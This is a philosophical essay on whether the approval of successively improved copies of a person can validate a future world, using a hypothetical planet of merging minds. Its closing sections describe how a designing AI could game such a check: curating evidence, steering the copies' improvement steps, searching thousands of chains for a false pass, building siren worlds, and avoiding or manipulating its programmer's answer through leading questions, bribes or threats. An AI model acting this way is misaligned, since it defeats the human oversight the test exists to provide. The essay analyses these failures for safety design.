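In the same discussion, Armstrong suggested counting the attractors of an extrapolation process. If there are only a few, he argued, the outcome depends more on the process than on the values a person started with. He imagined ten trillion moral starting points that lead to a thousand attractors. Picking out one of the starting points takes about 43 bits of information, but picking out one of the attractors takes only about 10. So at least 33 of the 43 bits that specify a person's starting values would have no effect on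 where she ended up.

Cousin_it answered that a small set of attractors might instead mean that objective morality exists. Armstrong replied that a thousand attractors would rule that out and show that the process was flawed. Another commenter, gjm, didn't see why. He argued that most methods of finding the best solution can start from infinitely many places but have only a limited number of acceptable places to stop, so a correct method of moral reflection might well do the same. A later reader, TheWakalix, thought Armstrong's complaint was that there was more than one attractor. But Larks suggested that morality could be "disjunctive", which would allow several different answers to be right.

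Gjm's reply is correct but incomplete. The number of end points can't distinguish a good method from a bad one, because long division and thorough enough brainwashing both lead everyone to the same answer. The operator would learn more by varying the procedure. Suppose he takes a hundred people through one course of improvement and nearly all their last copies approve of the planet, but when he takes the same people through an equally reasonable course, nearly all reject it. The verdict would then depend on the course and hardly at all on the person. If both courses led to approval, that would be some evidence that the copies were responding to the planet or to something people share, although the designers of the two courses might also have shared a prejudice.

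*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* proposes a similar measurement for AI systems that learn human values. Its author denies that all human values lead to one attractor, and suggests analysing how large the "fingerprints" are that an AI's creators leave on the result. The creators could leave them by setting the standards for what counts as a human value.

### No privileged procedure

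Larks also described two ways of making a person's desires consistent. One changes her ordinary desires to fit her desires about what to desire. The other adjusts both kinds until they agree, and usually changes less. Suppose the teacher feels disgust at merging bodies and wishes she didn't. The first method would remove the disgust, while the second might keep it and drop the wish if the disgust is closely connected to her respect for bodies in general. Both methods are reasonable, and a copy's opinion of the planet might depend on which one the operator used.

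Carlsmith's doubt that anything privileges one such procedure also applies to reflective equilibrium, the method many philosophers use, in which they adjust general principles and particular intuitions until they fit together. Anyone using this method has to decide how much a simple, elegant principle should count against a strong intuition. One suggestion is to use the balance that works in physics or statistics, but people can check the answers in those fields, and Carlsmith asks why the same balance should suit a subject that has no independent answers to check. His objection is strong on the ideal-advisor answer, but borrowing from science makes more sense on the detector answer, though facts about value might still be less tidy than facts about physics.

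The teacher's own choice of procedure may not be stable either. Carlsmith imagines that the arrangements a person would make for her own reflection depend on the weather, her breakfast, or the order in which she has read certain books. If someone asks her which of these situations best represents what she really wants, her answer may depend on the same factors.

It is also uncertain whether one person's values would converge as she reflected on them. *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* lists both possibilities. In one, there are no facts about what a person should value, but her reflection converges, so she can reasonably call the resulting values her real ones. In the other, her reflection diverges, and the result may depend on whether she drank a cup of coffee before starting or which philosophical argument she met first. Carlsmith calls this an empirical question and guesses that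 individuals would be fairly sensitive to where they start. He gives the example of someone who meets Suzy, moves to Delaware for her medical residency, reads the Stoic philosopher Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. A fully informed self's values might depend on similar accidents. These are guesses, since nobody has observed a person reflect for a thousand years.

Such disagreement does little harm when nearly all of a person's possible selves still agree. Carlsmith even thinks it may be right to prefer the world that any one of them would make to the one she would make without reflecting. But this helps only if they agree on the question the operator asked, and on the merging planet the two final copies disagree about whether thousands of minds have died.

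### Would other people's copies agree?

The operator could have started with the teacher's neighbour or a monk instead of the teacher. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider whether reflection would lead different people to agree. They ask whether most people with power would, in reasonably good conditions, reach the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) explains that readers who don't believe in objective moral facts can usually take "correct" to mean what they would prefer after some ideal process of reflection.

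The essay concludes that such convergence is unlikely. People already agree that health and wealth are valuable, but partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter both want people to be healthy. With enough technology, the first might turn lives into undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would find nearly worthless. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares people to two walkers who leave the same spot in any direction and must still be close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

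Past moral progress also doesn't show that the remaining progress will happen. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting and organizing, but chickens can't do that, and neither can digital minds designed to enjoy servitude and never complain. The inhabitants of the merging planet could be such minds, so it's possible that nobody there would ever object even if the mergers are wrong.

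Very capable AI advisers would remove many factual mistakes and obvious logical errors, but Forethought thinks a dilemma would remain. If there are objective moral facts, people are more likely to end up with the same beliefs, but the truth may be so alien that few want to act on it. If there are none, people's ideals will be closer to what already motivates them, but there is little reason for everybody's ideals to match. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. People would also differ in how they wanted to reflect.

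The operator is asking whether an outcome is good enough to allow, which is a less demanding question than MacAskill and Moorhouse's. They ask about a future with at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach, and they assume that very few futures are that good. Two copies who disagree completely about the best use of a galaxy might still agree that a particular planet is good enough to allow. So failure to converge is worse for an AI that uses approval as its goal than for an operator who uses it as a check. It can still affect a check, because copies who disagree about what a person is could disagree about whether a merger is a killing.

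How much the choice of original matters depends on why people would agree. Forethought describes one scenario in which beings with different preferences hardly converge at all, another in which humans converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs, and a third in which many humans, aliens and AIs all converge. The second scenario is popular, but the essay gives a reason to think it less likely. Shared human preferences seem too weak to lead everyone to such a precise target, so something about the world itself would have to draw them there, and it might draw aliens too. If convergence is broad, the teacher would do about as well as anybody else as the original, but if there is almost none, her chain would mostly show what she in particular would come to think.

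### Speaking for the people who must live there

Even a perfectly run chain gives only one person's judgement of a world that others have to live in. Whether she can speak for them depends on what the operator wants to know. Forethought distinguishes procedures that try to give everyone what they want from ones that combine people's best guesses about what is right. If the operator wants to know whether mergers kill, the teacher's last copy can answer for everyone as an expert witness can, though other witnesses may outweigh her. If he wants to know whether the inhabitants' own idealized values favour the planet, her approval is at best a prediction of theirs, and a poor one if people's idealized values don't converge.

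He could start some chains from the inhabitants, which would represent them better, but the inhabitants' builders would have influenced those chains from the start. He could also choose an unusually thoughtful human as the original, who might have better judgement but would be less typical. And people might not accept the verdict even if the copy was their own. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would call the idea of reflecting on the good confused, expect it not to change their views, or find their reflective self alien and unwelcome. So the teacher's approval may be a good reason to believe that a world is good without giving anyone permission to impose it.

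### Combining many chains

The operator can run several chains, starting from one person or many, and needs a rule for when the chains disagree. Suppose five chains each approve 90% of good worlds and 5% of bad ones, and assume for now that their errors are independent.

| Rule | False fails (share of good worlds) | False passes (share of bad worlds) | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one chain | 10% | 5% | Never |
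| Pass if at least three of five approve | 0.9% | 0.12% | Never |
| Pass only if all five approve, otherwise fail | 41% | 0.00003% | Never |
| Give a verdict only if all five agree | 0.001% | 0.00003% | 41% of good worlds, 23% of bad ones |

Of the rules in the table, a majority seems best because it reduces both kinds of error without leaving any world undecided, but its figures depend heavily on the chains being independent. In the two-order example, interviews-first chains always approve and letters-first chains always reject, so a majority of a thousand chains would only show which lesson the operator had put first more often. Majority rule also doesn't account for how much each side cares. Forethought notes that it could let most people ban something that matters little to them and a great deal to a minority. A majority of copies could likewise produce a false fail by that minority's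 values.

Requiring unanimity protects much better against false passes, unless all the chains share a flaw, but each added chain makes good worlds less likely to pass. If 101 independent chains each approve 90% of good worlds, only about one good world in 40,000 would pass. The operator also has to decide who may take part, because a single eccentric chain can block everything.

Bargaining changes the world instead of voting on it. In one of Forethought's examples, people with common-sense values get the Milky Way, utilitarians get all the other galaxies, and both groups get nearly everything they want. One standard rule, Nash bargaining, picks the outcome that maximizes

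$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B)$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are what the two sides get from a deal and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are what they get without one. Both sides have to do at least as well as they would with no deal. Suppose the interviews-first copy, A, values the planet as designed at 10 and the letters-first copy, B, values it at −10. A redesigned planet, where minds merge only for a day and then separate again, is worth 7 to A and 2 to B. If no deal means no planet, both fallback values are 0 and the redesign wins with a product of 14. If the original planet already exists and will stay there without a deal, A has 10 already and won't accept 7.

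A bargain can prevent a false fail by repairing a world that one side would have rejected. It can also create a false pass if B is right that mergers kill but drops her objection in exchange for something she wants elsewhere. On the detector answer, this is an odd way to settle a factual dispute, since two doctors who disagree about whether a patient is alive shouldn't trade concessions. Bargaining also makes threats possible. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. If anyone carries out such threats, the result could be worse than if there had been no bargain.

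The remaining choice is to treat disagreement as a failure of the test itself. The operator then learns nothing about the world and doesn't count it as bad. This almost eliminates false fails in the table, but a good world without a verdict may still go unbuilt. Chains will also probably agree about a planet full of screaming and split over the merging one, so the operator will often have no answer when he most needs one. He can get a partial answer by looking for narrower points of agreement. TsviBT, another commenter on Armstrong's post, proposed keeping only what a person would want under nearly every reasonable extrapolation, such as an end to involuntary human death, and expected less certainty about animals. The two final copies could agree that nobody who refuses to merge should have to, and the operator could insist on that even though they disagree about the planet.

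## Does approval after a change of preferences justify the change?

Each of the two copies who disagreed about the merging planet would probably say that her own course had improved her, but the course helped form the standards she judges it by. In the extreme case, a step only installs a preference for its own result. Suppose the operator gives C4 an injection that makes her love great mergers and feel glad she had the injection. The resulting copy, C5, will approve of the injection, and she would approve just as warmly if great mergers were mass killings. The operator therefore can't tell from her approval whether the step improved her.

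As with verdicts on worlds, the value of this approval as evidence depends on how often bad steps also get it. Suppose half of the steps on offer are improvements, and the resulting copies approve 99% of the improvements and 90% of the other steps. An approved step then has a 52% chance of being an improvement, up from 50% without the approval. Regret is again more informative, because about ten out of eleven steps that a copy regrets are bad. Asking C5 about the step is therefore useful mainly for finding out whether she regrets it.

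### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often rely, sensibly, on this kind of approval. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or see a film. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad of it the next day. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, which need not involve feeling happy. She then applies the same reasoning to a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a baby. If the girl conceives now, she will love her child and will not wish she had waited. It seems to follow that she should conceive now, but Harman thinks this conclusion is clearly wrong.

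Future gladness is clearly no guide when it comes from warped perceptions or misleading evidence. A drug might make someone happy with choices that are ruining her, or an explorer might be misled into thinking he has made a great discovery. The young mother's gladness comes from neither. She understands her situation and may even admit that things would have gone better if she had waited. She still prefers the world that has her child in it, and Harman considers this preference entirely reasonable.

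Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she won't be in a worse position then to know or evaluate things. A parallel principle for beliefs is more plausible. Beliefs are meant to be true, and the truth doesn't change from one day to the next, so a person can treat her better-informed future self as an expert. But what it is reasonable for her to prefer depends partly on whom she loves, which does change. At fourteen the girl has no child to love, so she doesn't yet have the mother's reason for being glad.

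Harman thinks future gladness is still usually a good reason to make a choice, because people are usually glad of choices that turned out well. But she thinks the reason fails if the gladness would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading evidence, love for someone, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The last two could easily arise in a chain. After a year of small mergers, C5 may love the minds she merged with and find C4's separate life hard to imagine.

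The operator can get around part of this problem by asking C5 whether the step made her a better judge, rather than whether she is glad of it. The answers can differ, since the young mother can be glad that she had her child at fourteen and still believe that it would have been better to wait. If C5's answer reports a belief about something that hasn't changed, C4 has some reason to treat her as an expert. But this works only if the step left C5's ability to form such beliefs intact. An injection could install the belief that great mergers are good just as easily as a fondness for them.

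### Comparing both outcomes

Harman also discusses parents who are deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that gives deaf people some hearing. If they decide against it, their child will grow into an adult whose character deafness has shaped, and they will love that adult and be glad of their decision. Harman argues that they should choose the implant anyway, because she thinks it is worse to be deaf than to hear. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, doubts that there is enough reason to believe this, and points out that many members of the Deaf community reject it. She agrees that the parents would reason badly if they refused the implant because they would later be glad of it, but she thinks the mistake is that they would be considering only the gladness that one of their options would produce.

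Howard instead proposes predicting the attitude each option would lead to. A decision on someone's behalf has support if that person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the opposite. Harman's evening of work passes this test. The implant does not, because the child would probably be glad either way, so the parents have to decide on other grounds. Howard's opposite case is Milo, the boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. His future attitudes don't support either choice.

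To make this comparison in a chain, the operator needs a second copy who skips the step. If C5 is glad to have had the injection and the copy who skipped it is glad to have been spared, neither copy's approval shows whether the injection was good. The basic test can't detect such a case because it never produces the second copy.

A copy could also pass Howard's comparison for a reason unrelated to the merits of the step. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, shows how this could happen, using a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a day or two, and you get the money whether or not you drink it. It seems impossible to form this intention, since by noon you will have no reason to drink. Michael Bratman explains this by proposing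 that you can intend to do something only if you expect that you won't regret doing it and would regret not doing it.

Hinchman adds to the toxin case an important lecture that afternoon, which you can't prepare for properly if you start thinking about the toxin again. Now you wouldn't regret drinking it without a second thought, and you would regret having stopped to reconsider. This meets Bratman's condition, but you still have no reason to drink. Similarly, a copy might be glad she took a step, and would have regretted not taking it, only because refusing would have meant another month of argument with the operator. Hinchman suggests asking whether you would regret having trusted the earlier self who made the decision. This question suits a chain in which every copy exists because her predecessor chose her, although an injection could also produce that trust.

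### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

A change in preferences can produce its own approval even if nobody planned it. The philosopher Jon Elster studied what he called adaptive preferences, like those of the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In Howard's summary of Elster's account, when a person's options shrink, her preferences shift without her noticing until she prefers something she can still have. Her contentment then looks just like putting up with a bad situation.

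Howard's example is an old clown from the Fratellini family who explained on television why there were so few good young clowns. He said, with gratitude, that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The son might value his walk because he loves clowning, or he might have made peace with the only career he had left. His father couldn't know in advance which it would be, so he couldn't justify the injury by his son's future gladness. He could also predict that a son with sound legs would be glad to have them, and that gladness would not be suspect.

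An operator could check for adaptation by giving the lost options back. If C5 has joined a merger she can't leave, her contentment may be like the fox's. He could offer her separation every week and see whether she still wants to stay. This would reveal a preference she holds only because she has no alternative, but it wouldn't reveal the effect of the injection, because C5 would turn down every offer.

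Adapted preferences can still matter. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from the perspective of one time in her life and unobjectionable from that of another. If an experience has changed her deeply, what she has adapted to may now be better for her than what she would otherwise have wanted. So the clown may be right to go on clowning at seventy, which is a reason not to stop him but doesn't excuse his father. Similarly, it might be wrong to end the mergers of minds that now live for merging, even if it was wrong to create such minds.

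### Experiences that nobody can value beforehand

Approval afterwards is unreliable, but relying only on what C4 thinks before the step may not be enough either. The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience shows why. Such an experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, and also changes what she cares about. In Paul's best-known example, you have a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it tell you that it is wonderful and that you can't understand it until you try. You don't know how much you would value being a vampire, and your friends' enthusiasm may be an effect of having become vampires.

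The teacher is in the same position with mergers, which is Sobel's problem of comparing lives again. Howard points out that hearing parents who can't imagine their deaf child's future can still ask deaf adults to predict what the child will come to think. The teacher could likewise ask minds that have merged. She could learn from their answers whether she would be content, but not whether her contentment would be evidence that merging is good. If merging makes everyone love merging, the approval of many merged minds is hardly better evidence than the approval of one.

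Paul suggests that people can decide whether to have such experiences by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. That may be a sensible way to decide about having children, but it doesn't tell an operator whether C5 will be a better judge than C4. The operator could leave transformative steps out of the chain, but if only someone who has merged can know whether a great merger kills anyone, the chain would then never produce a judge who knows.

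### Which self has authority?

Philosophers have discussed the same conflict between earlier and later selves in ordinary lives. In *Prudence*, Bricker judges whether a person's life was prudent by that person's own concept of the good, which may conflict radically with the one they hold at another time. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) gives the example of becoming a parent, which people know is likely to change what they value.

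Different rules about which self has authority can give different results even in a chain with one link. Suppose C0 can take one of three steps or none. The table shows how many points she gives each choice beforehand and how many points the resulting copy gives it afterwards. Every copy gives "no step" 5 points.

| Choice | C0's rating beforehand | Resulting copy's rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
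| No step | 5 | 5 |
| A much faster mind | 8 | 2 |
| A year of study | 6 | 6 |
| A year of small mergers | 1 | 10 |

If the earlier self has authority, C0 takes the faster mind. The resulting copy is lonely because she thinks a thousand times faster than everyone around her, but her regret doesn't count under this rule.

Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman shows the appeal of the rule. The nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years and, as a socialist, means to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it, and tells her to think of the man who asks as someone else, because the man she married will have ceased to exist. When he does ask, years later, she might well feel that he can't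 release her from a promise she made to his younger self. The teacher could leave similar instructions about any copy who wanted to drop her conviction that killing is wrong.

But the young man may be mistaken. If the older man has found out that moneylenders will take the land from the peasants within a year, his wife should listen to him. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give a more general reason against holding people to their earlier values. They simulated people whose AI assistants pull them towards a record of their past values, and found that a strong, constant pull can keep people from adapting as conditions change. The model assumes that each environment has a best set of values, and it scores people lower the further their values are from that set. It therefore shows what happens when there is something for values to adapt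 to, and the young nobleman would deny that becoming greedy is an adaptation to anything.

If the later self had authority, the year of small mergers would pass, because the copy who had merged would give it 10. This rule has some support. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, agrees with Parfit that the reasons people will have later sometimes have authority over what they should do now. But here the later self exists only if C0 takes the step, so C0 might reasonably doubt, as Rosati does, that she has to care what this altered self wants.

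*Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) offers a more careful way to consult later selves. Suppose that if you marry you will prefer being single, and if you stay single you will prefer being married. Bykvist proposes counting only how you feel about each life while you are leading it. If you would give marriage 6 while married and single life 3 while single, this suggests that you should marry, even though you will then wish you hadn't. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist also argues that we risk incoherence if we say that preferences determine what is better for us while desires determine what is good for us.

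In the table, the mergers also come out ahead on this comparison, scoring 10 against 6 for study. The injection does well too, since a step scores higher if it makes the resulting copy more enthusiastic. Harman gives a case against comparing how strongly people feel. Mary has four children and is barely coping, and a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the fifth child, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable, while if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad that she was prudent. Bykvist could reply that Mary should compare her feelings about whole lives, not about one child. But his theory is about what is good for the person choosing. Even if it is right about that, a copy's satisfaction with her own life doesn't make her a good judge of what is good for a planet.

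A rule that requires both selves to agree permits only the year of study, which both prefer to taking no step. It would also have protected the nobleman's peasants, because his younger self would never have agreed to keep the land. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes a stricter version from Carroll and colleagues, which accepts an AI's course of action only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Inaction always passes this test, but often little else does. If a copy who had merged would find a year of study worse than doing nothing, the teacher could not even study. Requiring agreement protects well against installed preferences, but it also blocks any improvement that the teacher can appreciate only afterwards.

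The last rule is a compromise from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. As Tomašev and colleagues summarize it, a rational choice follows a weighted combination of the values of one's past, present and expected future selves. If C0 and the resulting copy have equal weight, study scores 6, the mergers 5.5 and the faster mind 5. The faster mind scores highest if the later copy has less than a third of the weight, and the mergers score highest if she has more than five ninths. The result also depends on how strongly the later copy feels. If the mergers left her a little more enthusiastic, so that she gave them 12 instead of 10, they would outscore study even with equal weights. In a chain with fifty later copies who all shared an installed fondness, equal weights would leave the original with one fifty-first of the total.

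An operator could give installed preferences no weight, but would need a way to distinguish them from preferences that a copy acquired by learning.

### How the preference arose

The philosopher John Christman's answer is, roughly, that a preference is a person's own only if she would not reject it on learning how she came to have it. A woman who learns that she loves sailing because her father took her out every summer probably won't mind. If she learns instead that a boat company drugged her to make her love it, she may feel that the love isn't really hers.

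Other accounts look at a person's present attitude to her desires. According to Scanlon, Harry Frankfurt's early work treated a relation between a person's desires and her desires about those desires as a criterion of freedom, and his later work examined wholeheartedness. C5 is wholehearted about mergers after the injection, so nothing in her attitude suggests a problem. Christman's condition at least requires her to consider the injection itself.

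But the injection also made her glad to have had it. Howard discusses a similar case from the political philosopher John Rawls. A psychiatrist gives a patient a treatment, such as shock therapy, that replaces one of her philosophical beliefs, and afterwards she endorses both the new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist can defend the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it, but he can explain why she will be glad only by saying that he gave her the treatment. Rawls concludes that her later endorsement is irrelevant.

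Howard thinks he moves too quickly. All values have causes, and a child who hated piano lessons may grow up to value them for good reasons that she would never have had without them. It matters whether the patient merely has an implanted approval or now has values of her own that she can defend independently of the treatment. This distinction is sensible for piano lessons but harder to apply to C5, because the injection might also have affected which defences seem good to the patient.

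Christman anticipates some of this by requiring that whatever produced the preference has not also impaired the person's ability to reflect on it. His condition then works as a definition, but C5 can't verify by reflecting that her reflection is sound. She might reason excellently about everything else and still see nothing objectionable in the injection. Someone the injection hasn't affected has to check. C4 could try, but she may not understand enough. A copy who gets all of C5's lessons but not the injection would be better. If this copy rejects the way C5's fondness arose and C5 accepts it, the operator should suspect the injection. He should split this copy from the chain before the first doubtful change, since a copy who splits off at C4 inherits anything that went wrong at C2.

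This check is weakest for transformative experiences. If C5 has merged and accepts how her fondness arose, but the comparison copy hasn't merged and doesn't accept it, merging may have biased C5 or taught her something that nobody can learn from lessons. The operator can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

In one real case, a medical treatment altered the patient's capacity to judge it. Albert Leentjens and colleagues in the Netherlands reported in 2004 on a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical pulses through implanted electrodes, improved his movement but made him so manic that he was no longer competent to make decisions. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, the mania went away and his judgement returned, but he became bedridden. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind and severe physical disability, or on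 a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move. The doctors let him decide while he was off the stimulation and competent, and he chose to live with the stimulation.

The case for respecting his choice doesn't depend on anything he said while he was manic. He had also lived in both conditions, unlike someone deciding whether to become a vampire. But his unstimulated state wasn't neutral, since a man who can't leave his bed may care more about moving than he did when he was well. His consent also justified only the treatment, and didn't show that he was a fit judge of difficult questions while manic. Likewise, C4 may have every right to take a step she wants for her own sake, but that doesn't qualify C5 to judge a planet.

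The doctors could get a competent answer because they could reverse the effect on his mind. An operator could try the same with C5 by removing her new fondness, leaving her memories of merging in place, and asking her again about the step. Her approval would then count for more, although the memories alone might have changed her.

### A constraint based on the final preferences

Kanwal and Tran try to express in mathematics how an AI may change the people it deals with. They write $\theta_t$ for a person's preferences at time $t$, and $\tau$ for the whole trajectory from the start to a final time $T$, including the state of the world, the AI's actions, and the person's beliefs and preferences. One of their constraints, which they call reflective endorsement, measures

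$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ is the person's dissatisfaction with the trajectory, judged by her final preferences $\theta_T$. It is high if she would then have preferred some readily available alternative. An AI may follow a course of action only if this dissatisfaction stays within a set tolerance. The constraint is meant for cases in which something pleasant at the time leads to regret, or something unpleasant turns out to have been worthwhile.

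On its own, the constraint gives the wrong result in the injection case. Suppose an honest year of study leaves the teacher with some regrets and a dissatisfaction of 3, while the injection leaves her with none. If the tolerance is 1, the AI may give her the injection but may not let her study. The AI's actions help to determine $\theta_T$, so it can satisfy the constraint by changing how she judges the outcome instead of treating her well.

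Kanwal and Tran don't use it on its own. Another of their five constraints, bounded influence, compares the person's preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ with what they would have been under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

Here $d$ is a distance and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the ways things might go. The gap must stay below a cap at every moment, and its sum over time must stay within a budget. If the injection would move the teacher 4 units and the cap is 1, the AI may not use the injection.

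This is a real safeguard, but its formula compares only averages. If a policy is equally likely to move the teacher 4 units towards loving mergers or 4 units towards hating them, the average doesn't change and the policy passes. The remaining constraints wouldn't reliably stop the injection either. One prohibits making people's factual errors worse, but the teacher could become fond of mergers without making any factual error. Another limits conflict among a person's passing wants, goals, identity and values, but a thorough injection could change all of these together and leave her with less conflict than a year of honest study would.

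The cap also restricts good influence. A year of study might move the teacher 4 units too, and the baseline would then determine whether the AI may offer it. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor, which would permit roughly the changes a tutor would cause. Choosing the baseline therefore requires someone to decide beforehand which influences are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their framework needs further value judgements about which changes count as improvements, and that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for a person whose existing preferences come from something like addiction.

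## How could an AI obtain approval for a bad world?

An injection that makes a copy love great mergers would leave something for an operator to find. An AI could also win approval for a bad planet through choices that somebody has to make anyway. Suppose great mergers really are mass killings, and the AI that designed the planet also helps to run the test. It has four opportunities:

- It supplies the evidence about the planet, so it can show the copies long interviews with contented merged minds and put the farewell letters in an appendix.
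- It proposes the improvement steps, so it can offer C3 a year among people who admire mergers instead of an equally instructive year elsewhere.
- It can predict how many different chains would end, and run one that ends in approval.
- It can act before the chain starts, for example by redesigning the planet to suit the judge, or by making a refusal so costly that she would rather approve.

The AI doesn't have to lie to do any of this, and every copy may have good reasons to endorse her successor.

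### Choosing among chains

Suppose only one chain in 1,000 would wrongly approve this planet. An operator who picks a chain at random runs a 0.1% risk of a false pass. But an AI that can predict verdicts can look through many chains before it proposes one. If the chains' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ chains wrongly approves is

$$1 - 0.999^{n}$$

If each chain of improved copies independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving a bad world, the chance that at least one chain approves it is about 63% for 1,000 chains, 95% for 3,000 and 99.995% for 10,000. The AI won't run out of chains to try, since ten lessons can be taught in more than 3.6 million orders. At this rate, about 3,600 of those orders would end in approval.

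The chain that the AI finds contains accurate lessons and sincere endorsements, so an inspector who studied it closely might find nothing wrong. He would see the problem only if he knew about the thousands of other chains that the AI considered and dropped.

The calculation assumes that the chains are independent. If every chain would reach the same verdict on a planet, the AI gains nothing by searching among them. Chains that start from the same teacher are probably neither fully independent nor in complete agreement. Variation among chains lets an operator correct an occasional error by majority vote, but it also lets the AI select a chain that approves a bad planet.

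The AI can also select within a chain. In the earlier model, where each step moves a copy's values one unit left or right at random, a hundred steps typically end about 10 units from the teacher. Suppose the AI instead draws two candidates for each step and offers the one that leans further towards mergers. Both candidates lean the other way only a quarter of the time, so three quarters of the steps go towards mergers. That is an average gain of half a unit per step, which puts the end of the chain about 50 units from the teacher. Each copy still sees only one successor, one unit away from herself, and has no more reason to refuse than before.

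Even an AI that isn't hostile would search like this if it were trained to get worlds through the test, whether the worlds were good or bad. A well-meaning operator would do the same if he blamed the course after every rejection and tried another. He can prevent this search by fixing the number of chains in advance, randomizing the order of lessons and counting every verdict. The risk for this planet then returns to 0.1% per chain, but the AI can still choose which planet to submit.

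### Siren worlds

Armstrong imagines an evil AI that can only propose future worlds for people to inspect, each with a plan for bringing it about. It must faithfully carry out any plan they approve. The AI can still do harm by designing what he calls a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides something hideous.

Armstrong thinks a bad world could get his approval if it looked strange and a little frightening at first but hinted at something worth investigating. The more he investigated, the more the world would confirm his half-formed ideas about a good life, and he would feel that he was growing wiser. He would never look closely enough to find the suffering, because a whole future is far more complicated than anyone's methods of inspecting it. A chain of copies might be especially vulnerable to this, since C5 could easily mistake C6's growing enthusiasm for growing moral insight.

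The argument works without an evil AI. If siren worlds are possible, a thorough enough search for the world that a judge likes best will find one, just as a search through enough chains finds one that errs. Good worlds may be more common, since a siren world needs the suffering and machinery to hide it. But Armstrong also describes marketing worlds, which hide nothing evil and devote everything in them to impressing the judge. Happy people who are free to do as they like don't spend all day showing their happiness, so a world of puppets that do may get a higher score.

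Suppose 1% of possible worlds are good, one in a million is a siren world that the judge rates above every good one, and she rejects all the others. An AI that examines 10 million worlds will find about 100,000 good ones and ten siren worlds. If it submits the one she would rate highest, it will almost certainly submit a siren world. If it picks at random from all the worlds she would accept, the chance of a siren world is about 1 in 10,000.

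Armstrong therefore recommends choosing at random among acceptable worlds, or limiting the search in some other way. For example, people might choose only among the outcomes of 25 yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million worlds. He thinks a set that small is unlikely to include a marketing world, provided that none of the decisions puts an approval-seeking AI in charge.

However, limited search does not correct a judge's ordinary mistakes. If she also accepted 5% of the bad worlds, most of the worlds she accepted would be bad, as in the earlier Bayes example, and a random choice among them would probably be bad too.

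A better judge makes the AI's search longer. If only one world in a billion is a siren world for Cn, the AI has to examine about 3 billion worlds for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 3 million for the original judge. Improving the copies therefore helps only if it makes siren worlds rarer faster than the AI's capacity to search grows.

### When the verdict sets the AI's goal

An AI that will adopt the last copy's verdict as its own goal has a further reason to interfere, because some goals are easier to achieve than others. Armstrong analysed this problem in 2015 with a deliberately silly example. An agent assigns a 50% chance to baking cakes being right and a 50% chance to causing deaths being right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and can first ask its programmer which is right.

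A badly designed agent judges its future actions by its present, evenly divided values. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which is worth 0.5 to it now. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which are worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. The agent chooses not to ask, because it can then cause three deaths and be sure of getting 1.5.

A better agent judges its future actions by the values it will have then. For this agent, asking is worth 1 if the programmer says "cake" and 3 if the programmer says "death", an average of 2, so it asks. But if it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", asking is worth only 1. As long as it hasn't been told, it can still count three deaths as 1.5, so it doesn't ask and causes the deaths. If cakes were the easier option, it would go to some trouble to be told "cake".

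Armstrong lists ways such an agent could influence the answer. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, use leading questions, or pick examples that tend to provoke the reaction it wanted. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer itself. In a chain, the last copy has the programmer's role. An AI that must pursue whatever she approves has an easier task if she approves of a planet it has already built, so it has a reason to bring up mergers when C5 is exhausted.

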